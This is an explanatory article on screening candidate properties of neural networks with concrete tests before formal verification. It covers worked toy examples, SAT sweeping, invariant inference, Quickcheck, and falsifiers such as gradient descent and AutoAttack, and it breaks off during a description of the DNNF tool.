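# Testing candidate properties on concrete examples before formal verification of neural networks

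## What is a candidate property, and what can a single example settle?

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that a statement about its behaviour holds for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers pursue such proofs for networks that advise aircraft, control robots or recognise road signs, where a wrong output can do harm. The proofs are slow, and many attempts end without an answer. Running the network on one input usually takes a fraction of a second, and a single output that violates the statement disproves it. Many verification tools therefore search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if they find none.

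Conventional safety-critical software usually has a written specification to check against. Neural networks, however, learn from examples and often have no such specification, as Gopinath, Converse and colleagues observed in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A person or program must therefore propose properties the network should satisfy, and these proposals can easily be wrong.

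### Networks, properties and a small example

A neural network is a function F that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Verification research deals mostly with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is above zero and off when its output is zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on and off, the network is a linear function, so it is hard to reason about only because neurons can switch on and off as the input changes.

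A *property* is a statement of the form

for all x in X, P(F(x))

where X is the input region and P is a condition on the output. The region is often a box, which gives each input number a lower and an upper limit. It is convenient to express P through a single number, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, do so by requiring a function of the output to be positive. The closely related term *margin* will mean a number computed from the output that is negative exactly when the output violates P. A *candidate property* is one that someone or some program has proposed and that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A *counterexample* is an input in X on which the real network violates P.

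Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their definitions on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- N21 = ReLU(0.5 N11 − 0.2 N12) and N22 = ReLU(−0.5 N11 + 0.1 N12)
- y1 = N21 − N22 and y2 = N22 − N21

The outputs y1 and y2 are scores for two classes, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. Candidate A is the property that y1 is at least y2 for all x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1]. Its margin is y1 − y2.

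For the input (1, −1), the first hidden layer gives N11 = 2 and N12 = 0, the second gives N21 = 1 and N22 = 0, and the output is (1, −1), so candidate A passes. For the input (0.5, 0.5), N11 = 0 and N12 = 1, so N21 = ReLU(−0.2) = 0 and N22 = 0.1, and the output is (−0.1, 0.1). The margin is −0.2, so candidate A is false.

In a network this small, we can also calculate how much of the box violates the condition. The margin is negative exactly when N22 is larger than N21, which happens when N12 exceeds five times N11. In terms of the inputs, this means x2 > (2/3) x1. These inputs cover an area of 2/3 in a box of area 2, so one third of the box violates the condition. Ten inputs drawn uniformly at random from the box would all miss this region with probability (2/3)¹⁰, which is less than 2%, so random testing can refute candidate A without a theorem prover.

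### Why one failure counts for more than many passes

A property is a "for all" statement about the inputs in a region, so a single input that violates it is enough to disprove it. Proving the property requires accounting for every input in the region, and a continuous region contains infinitely many. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives this as the reason standard testing falls short in safety-critical settings, because a test checks one input vector and leaves the rest of the admissible set unchecked.

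Candidate A shows how badly passes can mislead. Every input with x2 at or below zero satisfies the condition, so someone who drew a million test inputs from that half of the box would see a million passes, even though the candidate is false. Judging how much evidence a long run of passes provides under better sampling requires assumptions about how the tester chose the inputs. If the region held only a handful of inputs, the tester could check them all and know whether the candidate holds, but regions of practical interest are almost never that small.

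Anyone can also check a counterexample by running the network, without trusting the program that found it. When two tools disagree in the annual competition for verification tools, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

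### What a verifier returns

A *falsifier* is a program that only searches for counterexamples, so it can refute a property but never prove one. A *verifier* tries to prove the property for the whole region and returns proved, violated (normally with a counterexample), or unknown. It returns unknown when its method is too coarse to decide or when it runs out of time. In the competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

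The heavy penalty reflects how much depends on soundness. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if it settles every property, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. It is harder to build a verifier that is both sound and useful, and an implementation can be unsound even when the method behind it has been proved sound. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that their method was sound and complete, but they acknowledged that their implementation could not guarantee soundness because it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

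The same authors proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. This places it among a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, but for which nobody knows a method of finding them that is fast in every case. The checking half is simple: given the input, run the network. For the hardness half, Katz and colleagues translated an arbitrary 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three true-or-false terms be true, and the task is to find values of the variables that satisfy every clause at once. In the translation each variable becomes an input with the value 0 or 1. Each clause becomes a small piece of network computing

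1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which equals 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the clauses. Its value reaches the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. (Extra neurons force inputs that could take any value between 0 and 1 to stay very close to one end or the other.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

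One of the competition's benchmarks uses such networks, built from 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none. A solution is a counterexample to the property that no input satisfies the formula. In 2026, two of the tools, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 solvable formulas but proved the property for none of the other 50. Four stronger tools settled all 100. Worst-case hardness evidently does not make every instance hard, though the weaker tools had more trouble with proofs than with counterexamples.

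### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Most current verifiers use *bound propagation*, which starts from the limits on the inputs and computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from those on the layer before. The simplest version works with intervals. For example, candidate A's condition is true on the lower half of its box, where x2 is between −1 and 0. On that half, the intervals are 0 to 2 for N11 and 0 to 1 for N12, so interval arithmetic allows N22 to reach −0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the margin to fall to −0.2. No input produces these values, because N11 is zero only at the corner (0, 0), where N12 is also zero. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent although both depend on the same inputs. More careful methods track that dependence by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carrying the resulting formulas back to the inputs. *Bridging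 Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. On the toy example, the straight lines improve the guaranteed margin from −0.2 to −0.1, which is still negative, so the answer is still "unknown" even though the property is true.

*Branch and bound* handles such cases by splitting the problem into smaller ones until each is proved or yields a counterexample. Suppose the verifier splits on whether N12 is on or off. If N12 is off, the input to N22 is −0.5 N11, which cannot be positive. If N12 is on, it equals x1 + x2, and the input to N22 is −0.4 x1 + 0.6 x2, which cannot be positive when x1 is at least 0 and x2 is at most 0. In both cases N22 is zero, the margin is 2 N21, and the property holds. Ren and colleagues describe this kind of splitting, on the state of a neuron.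 Li and colleagues describe an alternative that cuts the input box in two along one side, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once. Splitting on neurons makes a method complete because fixing every neuron's state leaves a linear problem, which can be solved exactly. However, n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Good bounds eliminate most of them early, but if the time budget runs out with pieces still open, the verifier has to return "unknown".

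### Local robustness and ACAS Xu

Researchers most often study *local robustness*, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input. Katz and colleagues call a network robust at x with radius δ if it assigns the same label to every input whose entries each differ from those of x by at most δ, so the region is a small box around x. For a classifier that picks the label with the highest score, the margin is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

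The other standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and they developed 45 networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the advisory with the lowest score is the one given. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in networks with continuous inputs. For comparison, a grid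 of 1.5 million points over five inputs has only about 17 values per input.

One of the ten properties tested was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier refuted it on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample therefore shows that the network violates the property, but people have to decide which of the two needs fixing.

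Candidates are worth screening because formal verification can take many hours. In 2017, proving that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks and timed out on the remaining four. Another property took 50 hours on a single network. Running time also depends heavily on the size of the region. At one input point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

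Verifiers have become far faster since. In the 2026 competition, the three best tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. But researchers have moved on to larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 local-robustness checks on six image classifiers. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of these undecided after 1,000 seconds each. On the network with the most timeouts, about one check in seven ran out of time.

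Some verification effort goes into statements that a quick test could have ruled out. In the 2017 experiments, the verifier took about 11 hours to find a counterexample to the claim that one network, after advising "weak left", would either repeat that advice or report no conflict as long as the vertical separation was large. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. Because a proof attempt may take minutes or hours, it matters which candidates get one.

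## How well does testing before proving work for ordinary software and hardware?

Chip designers had to limit how many proofs they attempted long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. After design software rewrites a circuit to make it smaller or faster, the designer must show that the new version gives the same outputs as the old one for every combination of input bits. Equivalence checkers split this task into many small candidate properties, each stating that two internal nodes always carry the same value. Two circuits with 1,000 nodes between them have 499,500 pairs, far too many to attempt a proof for each.

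### SAT sweeping

Engineers use SAT sweeping to choose which pairs of circuit nodes to try to prove equal. *SMT-Sweep* (2025) describes it as a loop. The tool runs the circuit on random inputs and groups the nodes that had the same values on all of them. It then takes two nodes from a group and builds a miter, a small circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the two differ. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, searches for an input that makes the miter output 1. If no such input exists, the nodes are equal and the tool merges them. Otherwise, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and the tool adds it to the simulation set.

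Three nodes with input bits a, b and c are enough to show the loop (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1):

- p = a AND (b OR c)
- q = (a AND b) OR (a AND c)
- r = (a AND b) XOR (a AND c)

Suppose the random inputs happen to be the first four in this table.

| Input abc | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
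| 111 (from the solver) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three nodes agree so far, so they form one group. The tool runs the solver on p and r, and the solver returns 111. Simulating that input separates r from both p and q, so q and r need no solver call. The solver then finds no difference between p and q, and the tool merges them, which settles all three pairs with two solver calls. In a large circuit, simulation avoids many more calls, because one new input gives another value for every node and can split many groups at once. Each merge also shrinks the formulas in later solver calls.

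The nodes p and r differ on one input in eight. Four random inputs miss that difference 59% of the time, but 64 miss it only about once in 5,000 attempts. A processor can simulate all 64 in one pass because a single instruction applies AND to 64 bits. Some false candidates are much harder to detect. A node that computes the AND of 32 input bits equals 1 on only one of about 4.3 billion combinations. After a million random inputs, it would almost certainly still look like a constant zero, although a solver finds the exception at once by setting every bit to 1. The choice of simulation inputs therefore matters. In *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues list more intelligent simulation as one way to speed up these tools.

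The method remains in use. *FRAIG-BMC* (2025) applies it to bounded model checking, which searches for a violation within a fixed number of clock cycles.

### Invariants from observed runs

The candidates in a circuit are obvious because any two nodes might be equal, but in a program someone has to think of them. The usual candidate is an invariant, a statement that is true whenever execution reaches a particular point, such as "x is less than the length of the array". Invariants help people understand code and help checkers prove it safe, but programmers rarely write them down.

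Daikon, a tool from the early 2000s, proposes invariants from the values it records for a program's variables while the program runs its test suite. It fills in a fixed list of templates (x equals a constant, x ≤ y, z = ax + by + c, an array is sorted, and so on) with every suitable combination of one, two or three variables, and drops a candidate at the first recorded value that contradicts it. According to Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, this keeps the computation manageable because false candidates tend to fail early, so most of the computation is spent on those that survive.

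When a candidate property holds in every observation, Daikon computes the probability that this would happen by chance and reports the property only if that probability is below a limit set by the user. For example, if a variable were equally likely to take any of ten values, including zero, three observations would all be nonzero 73% of the time, so they would be weak evidence that the variable is never zero.

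Nimmer and Ernst passed the surviving candidates to ESC/Java, a checker that analyzes source code without running it. On a small array-based stack, ESC/Java proved all 70 of the invariants it could express. On a program for disjoint sets, it proved 80 of 82. The other two held in the tests but not in general. That program stores sets in an array s, where each entry either points to another member of the same set or is −1, which marks the set's leader. For example, one of Daikon's candidates was that the second-to-last entry never points to the last element. This is false, but it passed every run because no test joined those two elements in that way.

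In a later, larger study, *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) ran Daikon and ESC/Java on 11 Java programs. They used ESC/Java to try to prove that no run-time errors occur. They then counted how many of the invariants Daikon reported were proved by ESC/Java, and how many invariants ESC/Java needed that Daikon had not reported.

| Program | Lines of code | Proved / reported | Needed but missing |
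|---|---|---|---|
| FixedSizeSet | 28 | 16 / 16 | 0 |
| DisjSets | 29 | 32 / 32 | 0 |
| StackAr | 50 | 25 / 25 | 0 |
| QueueAr | 56 | 42 / 42 | 13 |
| Graph | 99 | 15 / 15 | 2 |
| GeoSegment | 116 | 38 / 38 | 0 |
| RatNum | 139 | 25 / 27 | 1 |
| StreetNumberSet | 201 | 22 / 29 | 1 |
| Vector | 202 | 100 / 102 | 2 |
| RatPoly | 498 | 70 / 80 | 1 |
| MapQuick | 1,031 | 145 / 148 | 35 |
| Total | 2,449 | 530 / 554 | 55 |

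ESC/Java proved 96% of the candidate invariants that had survived testing. This figure excludes invariants that followed logically from others. Including them would have raised it, because ESC/Java could prove nearly all of those too.

Nimmer and Ernst got the 96% after extending most of the test suites, so a program's existing tests may do worse. For DisjSets, they added 15 lines, which raised the number of method calls from 745 to about 12,000. The percentage also covers only the candidates that survived the test runs, so it doesn't measure how many false ones the runs removed. Some of the 530 "proved" invariants could also be false, because ESC/Java is not sound. For instance, it ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that every loop runs at most once.

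Testing was not free either. For MapQuick, which finds driving directions, Daikon needed 28 minutes to analyse the values from 3.4 million method calls.

### Houdini: filtering with the checker itself

The checker can also filter candidate properties without any program runs. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that guesses many annotations for a program and uses ESC/Java to verify or refute them. Houdini deletes the refuted annotations and runs the checker again, because the checker may have relied on them to verify others. It stops when ESC/Java refutes none of the remaining annotations.

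Filtering candidates by running the program can keep false ones, while filtering by proof can delete true ones. Take a counter n that starts at 0, a program whose only method adds 2 to it, and three candidates: n ≥ 0, n ≤ 10 and n ≠ 7. A test that calls the method three times sees the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, so it keeps all three candidates, even though n ≤ 10 is false. Houdini assumes that all three hold before a call and checks whether each still holds afterwards. It deletes n ≤ 10, because 10 would become 12. It also deletes n ≠ 7, because 5 would become 7, although n ≠ 7 is true because the counter is always even and never reaches 5. If the candidates had included "n is even", Houdini would have kept both that and n ≠ 7.

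A candidate that fails a test is false, but Houdini may delete a true candidate because the checker could not prove it from the available annotations. However, Houdini needs no test suite, and every candidate it keeps has passed the checker. The two methods can also be combined, using tests to remove plainly false candidates before the checker runs.

### Testing conjectures in theorem provers

In an interactive theorem prover, a person guides the proof and the program checks each step. Mathematicians and engineers can lose days trying to prove a false statement. *Random testing in Isabelle/HOL* (Berghofer and Nipkow, 2004) reports that people who build large formal theories spend considerable time finding errors in their definitions and conjectures through failed proofs. *Nitpick* (Blanchette and Nipkow, 2009) suggests that most "theorems" first given to such a prover are false, usually because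 of a typo or a missing assumption. The paper calls its evidence anecdotal, but if the claim is even roughly right, a quick test should come before almost every proof.

The standard way to run such a test comes from QuickCheck, a Haskell tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000. The user writes a property as an ordinary function that returns true or false. QuickCheck generates random values of the function's argument types and reports any that make it return false. Berghofer and Nipkow brought the idea to the prover Isabelle, where the tool is called Quickcheck. They also worked out a general method for producing random lists, trees and other recursive structures.

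Suppose someone conjectures that joining two lists and reversing the result is the same as reversing each list and then joining them in the original order. The lists [1] and [2] refute this, because joining and then reversing them gives [2, 1], while reversing each and then joining them gives [1, 2]. The correct law joins the reversed lists in the opposite order. Nearly any pair of random non-empty lists exposes the mistake.

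Premises make random testing much weaker. Consider the claim that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted. A random list of ten different numbers is already sorted with probability 1 in 3,628,800, so nearly every test of that length passes only because the premise fails, and the insertion function could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Later versions of Quickcheck include techniques for conjectures with premises, and they can also try all small values in turn. (A box-shaped input region for a neural network avoids this difficulty, since a program can draw points directly from inside the box.)

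Quickcheck also requires a conjecture that the computer can evaluate, which rules out many mathematical statements. Nitpick handles more of them by replacing infinite types with small finite subsets and passing the resulting formula to a SAT-based search. In a longer paper, also called *Nitpick*, Blanchette and Nipkow compared it with other model finders for higher-order logic, the logic that Isabelle uses, on Isabelle theories and a standard problem library. Nitpick found more counterexamples. It can still miss counterexamples when a conjecture fails only on large structures.

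### Candidates written by language models

Language models now also propose candidate properties, and a large share of them are wrong. Much of this work concerns loop invariants, which must hold before and after every pass through a loop. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing (2025)* found that models given a series of guiding instructions wrote invariants that a verifier accepted at most 49% of the time.

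Despite these high failure rates, several recent systems send each candidate straight to a solver without a quick test first. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), the solver Z3 checks three conditions: the invariant holds when the loop starts, each pass preserves it, and it implies the required result when the loop ends. If Z3 finds a violation, the system returns the concrete values to the language model as a hint for its next attempt. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool for C programs, describes a similar cycle in which the tool keeps the valid invariants for its own proof and returns the invalid ones to the model.

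Researchers disagree about how much to process the candidates. LaM4Inv, a 2024 system, filters the conditions that a model writes and recombines the useful ones into a valid invariant. *Quokka* (2025) argues for skipping these steps. Its method uses a verifier to check only whether the candidate is valid and whether it helps prove the target, then measures whether the whole proof became faster. The speed measurement matters because a true invariant doesn't always make the proof faster.

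Test runs would remove only the failures in these systems that come from false candidates. In the example with the counter, n ≠ 7 is true, so no run of the program can refute it, yet a solver rejects it when it is checked alone. Short loops probably also keep solver calls fast, so a test stage would save little time.

Other researchers test properties without proving them. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers properties Python code should have and tests them on generated inputs. It found bugs in widely used packages, including NumPy and Pandas. The researchers still had to validate its bug reports extensively by hand, because a failed test can mean that the agent inferred the wrong property.

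### Why the filter is strong in some settings and weak in others

Random simulation works so well in SAT sweeping partly because the simulator and the solver compute exactly the same function on bits, with nothing rounded or left out. Software checkers often reason about a simplified program. For example, ESC/Java ignores overflow, so it would accept n ≥ 0 for the counter in the Houdini example. On a real machine, that Java counter would overflow and become negative after about 1.07 billion calls, making the property false, but a test suite would need more than a billion calls to reveal this. Similarly, many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, while the running network uses rounded arithmetic.

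How well testing works also depends on the form of the inputs. A generator can use types to build valid lists or trees, and a false property of lists often fails on a list of one or two elements. Useful database queries and compressed images are harder to generate, because they must be well formed to reach most of the code and must also trigger the unusual case that the programmer overlooked.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) shows how badly testing can do under those conditions. A logic bug makes software break an implicit rule about how it should behave. The researchers took 21 known bugs from SQLite, a database, and three libraries for images and data compression. In one set of trials, they told the language model Claude Mythos 5 which rule each program was supposed to obey. In effect, the model had to find a counterexample to a candidate property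 that the researchers already knew was false.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, found only one of 21 bugs even with an AI model's help, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The model found 20 when it reviewed the code instead, and all 21 when it attempted informal proofs of correctness. Every success required an input on which the faulty and repaired programs behaved differently, so fuzzing had missed counterexamples that existed. Memory may have helped with the older bugs, since Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall most of those disclosed by 2024. They could recall at most one of the 11 disclosed since, so memory cannot explain the whole result.

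These bugs were hard to find, since they had gone unnoticed in published software until someone reported them. Many candidates in a new batch fail on a large share of inputs, and the first few tests remove those. The remaining false candidates fail rarely, so another thousand inputs of the same kind will catch far fewer. SAT sweeping therefore switches to a solver, which searches for the rare differences. Each input that reveals a difference becomes a test for all the remaining candidates.

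## How is a counterexample searched for and confirmed?

Because each test of a neural network gives a numerical margin as well as a pass or fail, a tester can run a guided search after trying random inputs and before turning to a solver. An input that passes with a margin of 0.01 is probably closer to a violation than one that passes with a margin of 5, so a falsifier can use the margins from earlier inputs to choose the next one.

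How much this helps depends on how rare the violations are. Candidate A failed on a third of its box, so almost any search would refute it. Candidate B makes the same claim about the toy network, that y1 is at least y2, but over a smaller box, where x1 still runs from 0 to 1 and x2 runs only from −1 to 0.01. The violations still lie where x2 > (2/3) x1, which in this box is a triangle 0.015 wide and 0.01 high in one corner, about 0.0074% of the area.

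### Stored data, corners and random points

The easiest test inputs to use are those already run through the network. A team that trains a network normally keeps a test set, often with the network's outputs. The team can then check a candidate property by selecting the stored inputs that lie in the property's region and looking at their outputs, without running the network again. This works for properties that cover a large region, but it is almost useless for local robustness, because a tiny box around one photograph contains no other stored photograph. Stored inputs also tend to resemble the training data, where the network usually performs best, so a false candidate can easily pass on all of them.

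The next points to test are the corners of the box. One of candidate B's four corners, (0, 0.01), gives a margin of −0.002, which refutes the candidate. Corners are good places to look because, if the network were linear on the whole box, the lowest margin would always occur at one of them. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, so the lowest margin can also lie where two pieces meet. Candidate B's lowest margin is −0.004, at (0.01, 0.01), which is the point on an edge of the box where neuron N11 switches off. Testing every corner also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. That is 32 for an ACAS Xu network but about 10²³⁶ for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

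Sampling points uniformly at random requires only the ability to run the network. If a fraction p of the box violates the condition, N independent points include at least one counterexample with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For candidate B, 1,000 points give a chance of about 7%, and about 9,300 points give an even chance. Running the toy network 9,300 times is easy, but if p is ten times smaller, the same chance takes about ten times as many runs.

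### Spreading the points and refining the best ones

Random points form clusters and leave gaps. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points designed to fill a box evenly. In one dimension it begins 0, 1/2, 3/4, 1/4, 3/8, 7/8, 5/8, 1/8, so each new batch falls into the gaps left by the points before it. Even coverage helps when the violating region is larger than the gaps. It would help little with candidate B, because the triangle is smaller than the spacing between 1,000 evenly spread points in that box, which is about 0.03.

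SobolBox, a falsifier that entered the 2025 and 2026 competitions, uses Sobol points mainly to decide where to search harder. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first checks whether any Sobol point is already a counterexample. If none is, it selects the regions with the most extreme outputs and refines them with two optimisers. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points around the input box, drawing each towards the best places it and the group have found. L-BFGS-B then goes downhill from a promising point, using changes in the slope between steps to judge how far to move. SobolBox also searches for counterexamples near the resulting optima.

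SobolBox treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture. A black-box method can still estimate slopes by changing one input number at a time and rerunning the network. Each estimate takes at least n + 1 runs for n inputs, which is quick for ACAS Xu but slow for images. SobolBox's Sobol point generator also stops at 21,201 dimensions, and the tool returns "unknown" for anything larger.

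*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025), an earlier tool by the same author, uses the simplest form of this approach. It chooses test points by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal slices and spreads the points across all of them. The tool draws 20 points per input, or 100 for ACAS Xu, and refines only the most promising region. It took 319 seconds in total to test 50 combinations of network and property without a graphics processor. It found counterexamples for 15, left 15 undecided and reported that the property held for the other 20. Those 20 results are not proofs, because they rest on the most extreme outputs the search found.

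### Search without gradients

A falsifier can also use its samples to shrink the box. Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, built such a tool, called FFN, and ran it on ACAS Xu. It first turns the property into a goal for one output. To refute the property that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, for example, it searches for inputs that make that score as high as possible. Each round then has four steps:

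1. Draw 150 random points from the current box and run the network on them. Stop if one is a counterexample.
2. Separate the points with the best values of the chosen output from the rest.
3. Pick one of the good points and one of the inputs at random.
4. For each bad point, cut that input's range at a random place between the good point and the bad one, so that the bad point falls outside.

If the good point has x1 = 0.02 and a bad one has x1 = 0.4, the new upper limit for x1 might be 0.15. Each round shrinks the box towards the part that looks most promising. This may exclude the only counterexamples, so the tool starts again with new random numbers when every range has become tiny, and it gives up after 60 seconds.

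Das and Mohalik ran the tool 100 times on each network. The "clear of conflict" property (property 2 in the standard list) is false for 43 of the 45 networks, and the tool found a counterexample for all 43. It succeeded in more than 90 runs on 36 of them, where the average number of samples ranged from 35 to 69,740. The network that needed the most samples was the only one of these 36 on which the tool sometimes failed, succeeding in 96 runs. On the other seven networks, it succeeded in 90 runs or fewer.

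On 19 of the 36, the average was below 150 samples, so the tool typically succeeded in its first round, before it had shrunk anything, and plain random testing would have done equally well. On three networks, properties 3 and 4 failed at the first sample. Shrinking matters for the harder networks, though success there still depends partly on luck. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the best verifiers settle every standard ACAS Xu instance. Still, the same property could take 35 samples on one network and 70,000 on another of the same size and purpose, and nobody could have predicted which from the property alone.

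BoxRL-NNV reported that property 2 held for two of the networks that FFN refuted in all 100 runs. BoxRL-NNV missed the violations using 100 points and a single refinement, while FFN needed an average of 170 samples for one network and 986 for the other.

### Projected gradient descent

Someone who has the network's weights can compute slopes directly instead of estimating them from samples. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the slope of the margin m with respect to every input number at once. This list of slopes is called the gradient, written ∇m. Computing it takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network, whether there are five inputs or 30,000.

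Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

x_new = clip(x − α · sign(∇m(x)))

Here α is the step size. The sign function replaces each slope by +1, 0 or −1, so every input number with a nonzero slope moves by α in the direction that lowers the margin. If the network were linear, no other step that changes each input number by at most α would lower the margin more. The clip function then moves any number outside its range back to the nearest limit. The search stops when the margin becomes negative or when it runs out of steps.

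For candidate B, start at (0.5, 0) with α = 0.1. Both first-layer neurons equal 0.5, N21 is 0.15 and N22 is off, so the margin is 0.3. The gradient is (0.6, −1.4), so the update lowers x1 and raises x2. That gives (0.4, 0.1), which lies outside the box, and clipping brings it back to (0.4, 0.01). The slopes stay the same over the next few steps, and the search continues along the upper edge:

| Step | Point | Margin |
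|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.300 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.01) | 0.226 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.01) | 0.166 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.01) | 0.106 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.01) | 0.046 |
| 5 | (0, 0.01) | −0.002 |

Five PGD steps found a counterexample to the candidate that 1,000 random points would probably have missed. The search ended at a corner of the box, which is common because signed steps push each input towards one of its limits as long as the slope for that input keeps the same sign. When a box has too many corners to try them all, PGD is a quick way to choose a promising one.

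### Flat regions, masked gradients and restarts

The same search fails with a smaller step. Starting again from (0.5, 0) with α = 0.01, it moves along the same edge and reaches (0.02, 0.01) after 48 steps. At that point the input to N21 is −0.001 and the input to N22 is −0.002, so both neurons are off. Both outputs, the margin and the gradient are then zero, so the update no longer moves the point, although the nearest violations are only 0.005 away.

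The flat region is a thin wedge next to the violating triangle. Along the edge x2 = 0.01, it runs from x1 = 0.015 to about 0.023. A step of 0.1 will usually jump across it, while a step of 0.01 lands in it five times out of six. Large steps can also jump over a small violating region, so they are not better in general. They worked here because clipping stopped the search at x1 = 0, inside the triangle. Many implementations start with large steps and reduce them later.

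Restarting from random points is the usual remedy, and on candidate B it works even with the small step. Nearly half of the starting points in the box lead the search first to the edge x1 = 0, from which it climbs into the triangle without meeting the flat wedge. Most of the others lead to the upper edge, where about one search in six reaches the triangle. More than half of the random starts succeed, so five would all fail only about 1% of the time. Restarts rarely succeed this often in a large network, and they do not help when the whole region around the counterexamples is flat.

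Gradients can also be uninformative almost everywhere. Researchers call such gradients masked because they hide the direction in which the output would change. One of the competition's benchmarks uses traffic-sign recognition networks that contain a sign function, which turns every value into +1 or −1. The function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so PGD can't use exact gradients to choose a direction. A tester can compute the gradient with a smooth approximation instead, but must still check the result on the original network.

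Sometimes the search fails because of the quantity it minimises. Attacks on classifiers often use the probability the network assigns to the correct class, which it computes from the scores through an exponential function. If the correct class's score is 200 points above all the others, the probability of every other class is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer rounds it to zero and the gradient becomes exactly zero. The margin, which is the difference between the scores, still has a useful gradient at the same input. A tester who sees PGD fail should therefore check whether the margin changed during the search, because a search that didn't change it has hardly tested anything.

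Because these failures have different causes, combining several attacks works better than running one of them for longer. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and minimise different functions of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary between two classes. The fourth changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, so it needs only the scores, not the gradient. AutoAttack needs the most computation of these searches. It is also designed for the local robustness of classifiers, and many useful properties have a different form.

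### Rewriting other properties as robustness problems

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer overcame this restriction in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. Their tool, DNNF, keeps the attacks unchanged and adds layers to the network so that a violation of the original property becomes a change of class in the extended network.

DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, takes a 200 by 200 pixel image and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. One property to test is that the steering angle stays between −5 and 5 degrees whenever the probability of collision is at most 0.1. Standard adversarial attacks cannot be used on this property, because they are designed for networks that output classes, and DroNet does not.

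DNNF begins by negating the property and splitting the result into cases. A violation means that the probability is at most 0.1 and the angle is either below −5 or above 5, which makes two cases, and each becomes a separate problem. For each case the tool adds a layer before the network and two after it:

- The layer in front takes numbers between 0 and 1 and stretches them to the limits of the input region. An attack can then always search the same simple box.
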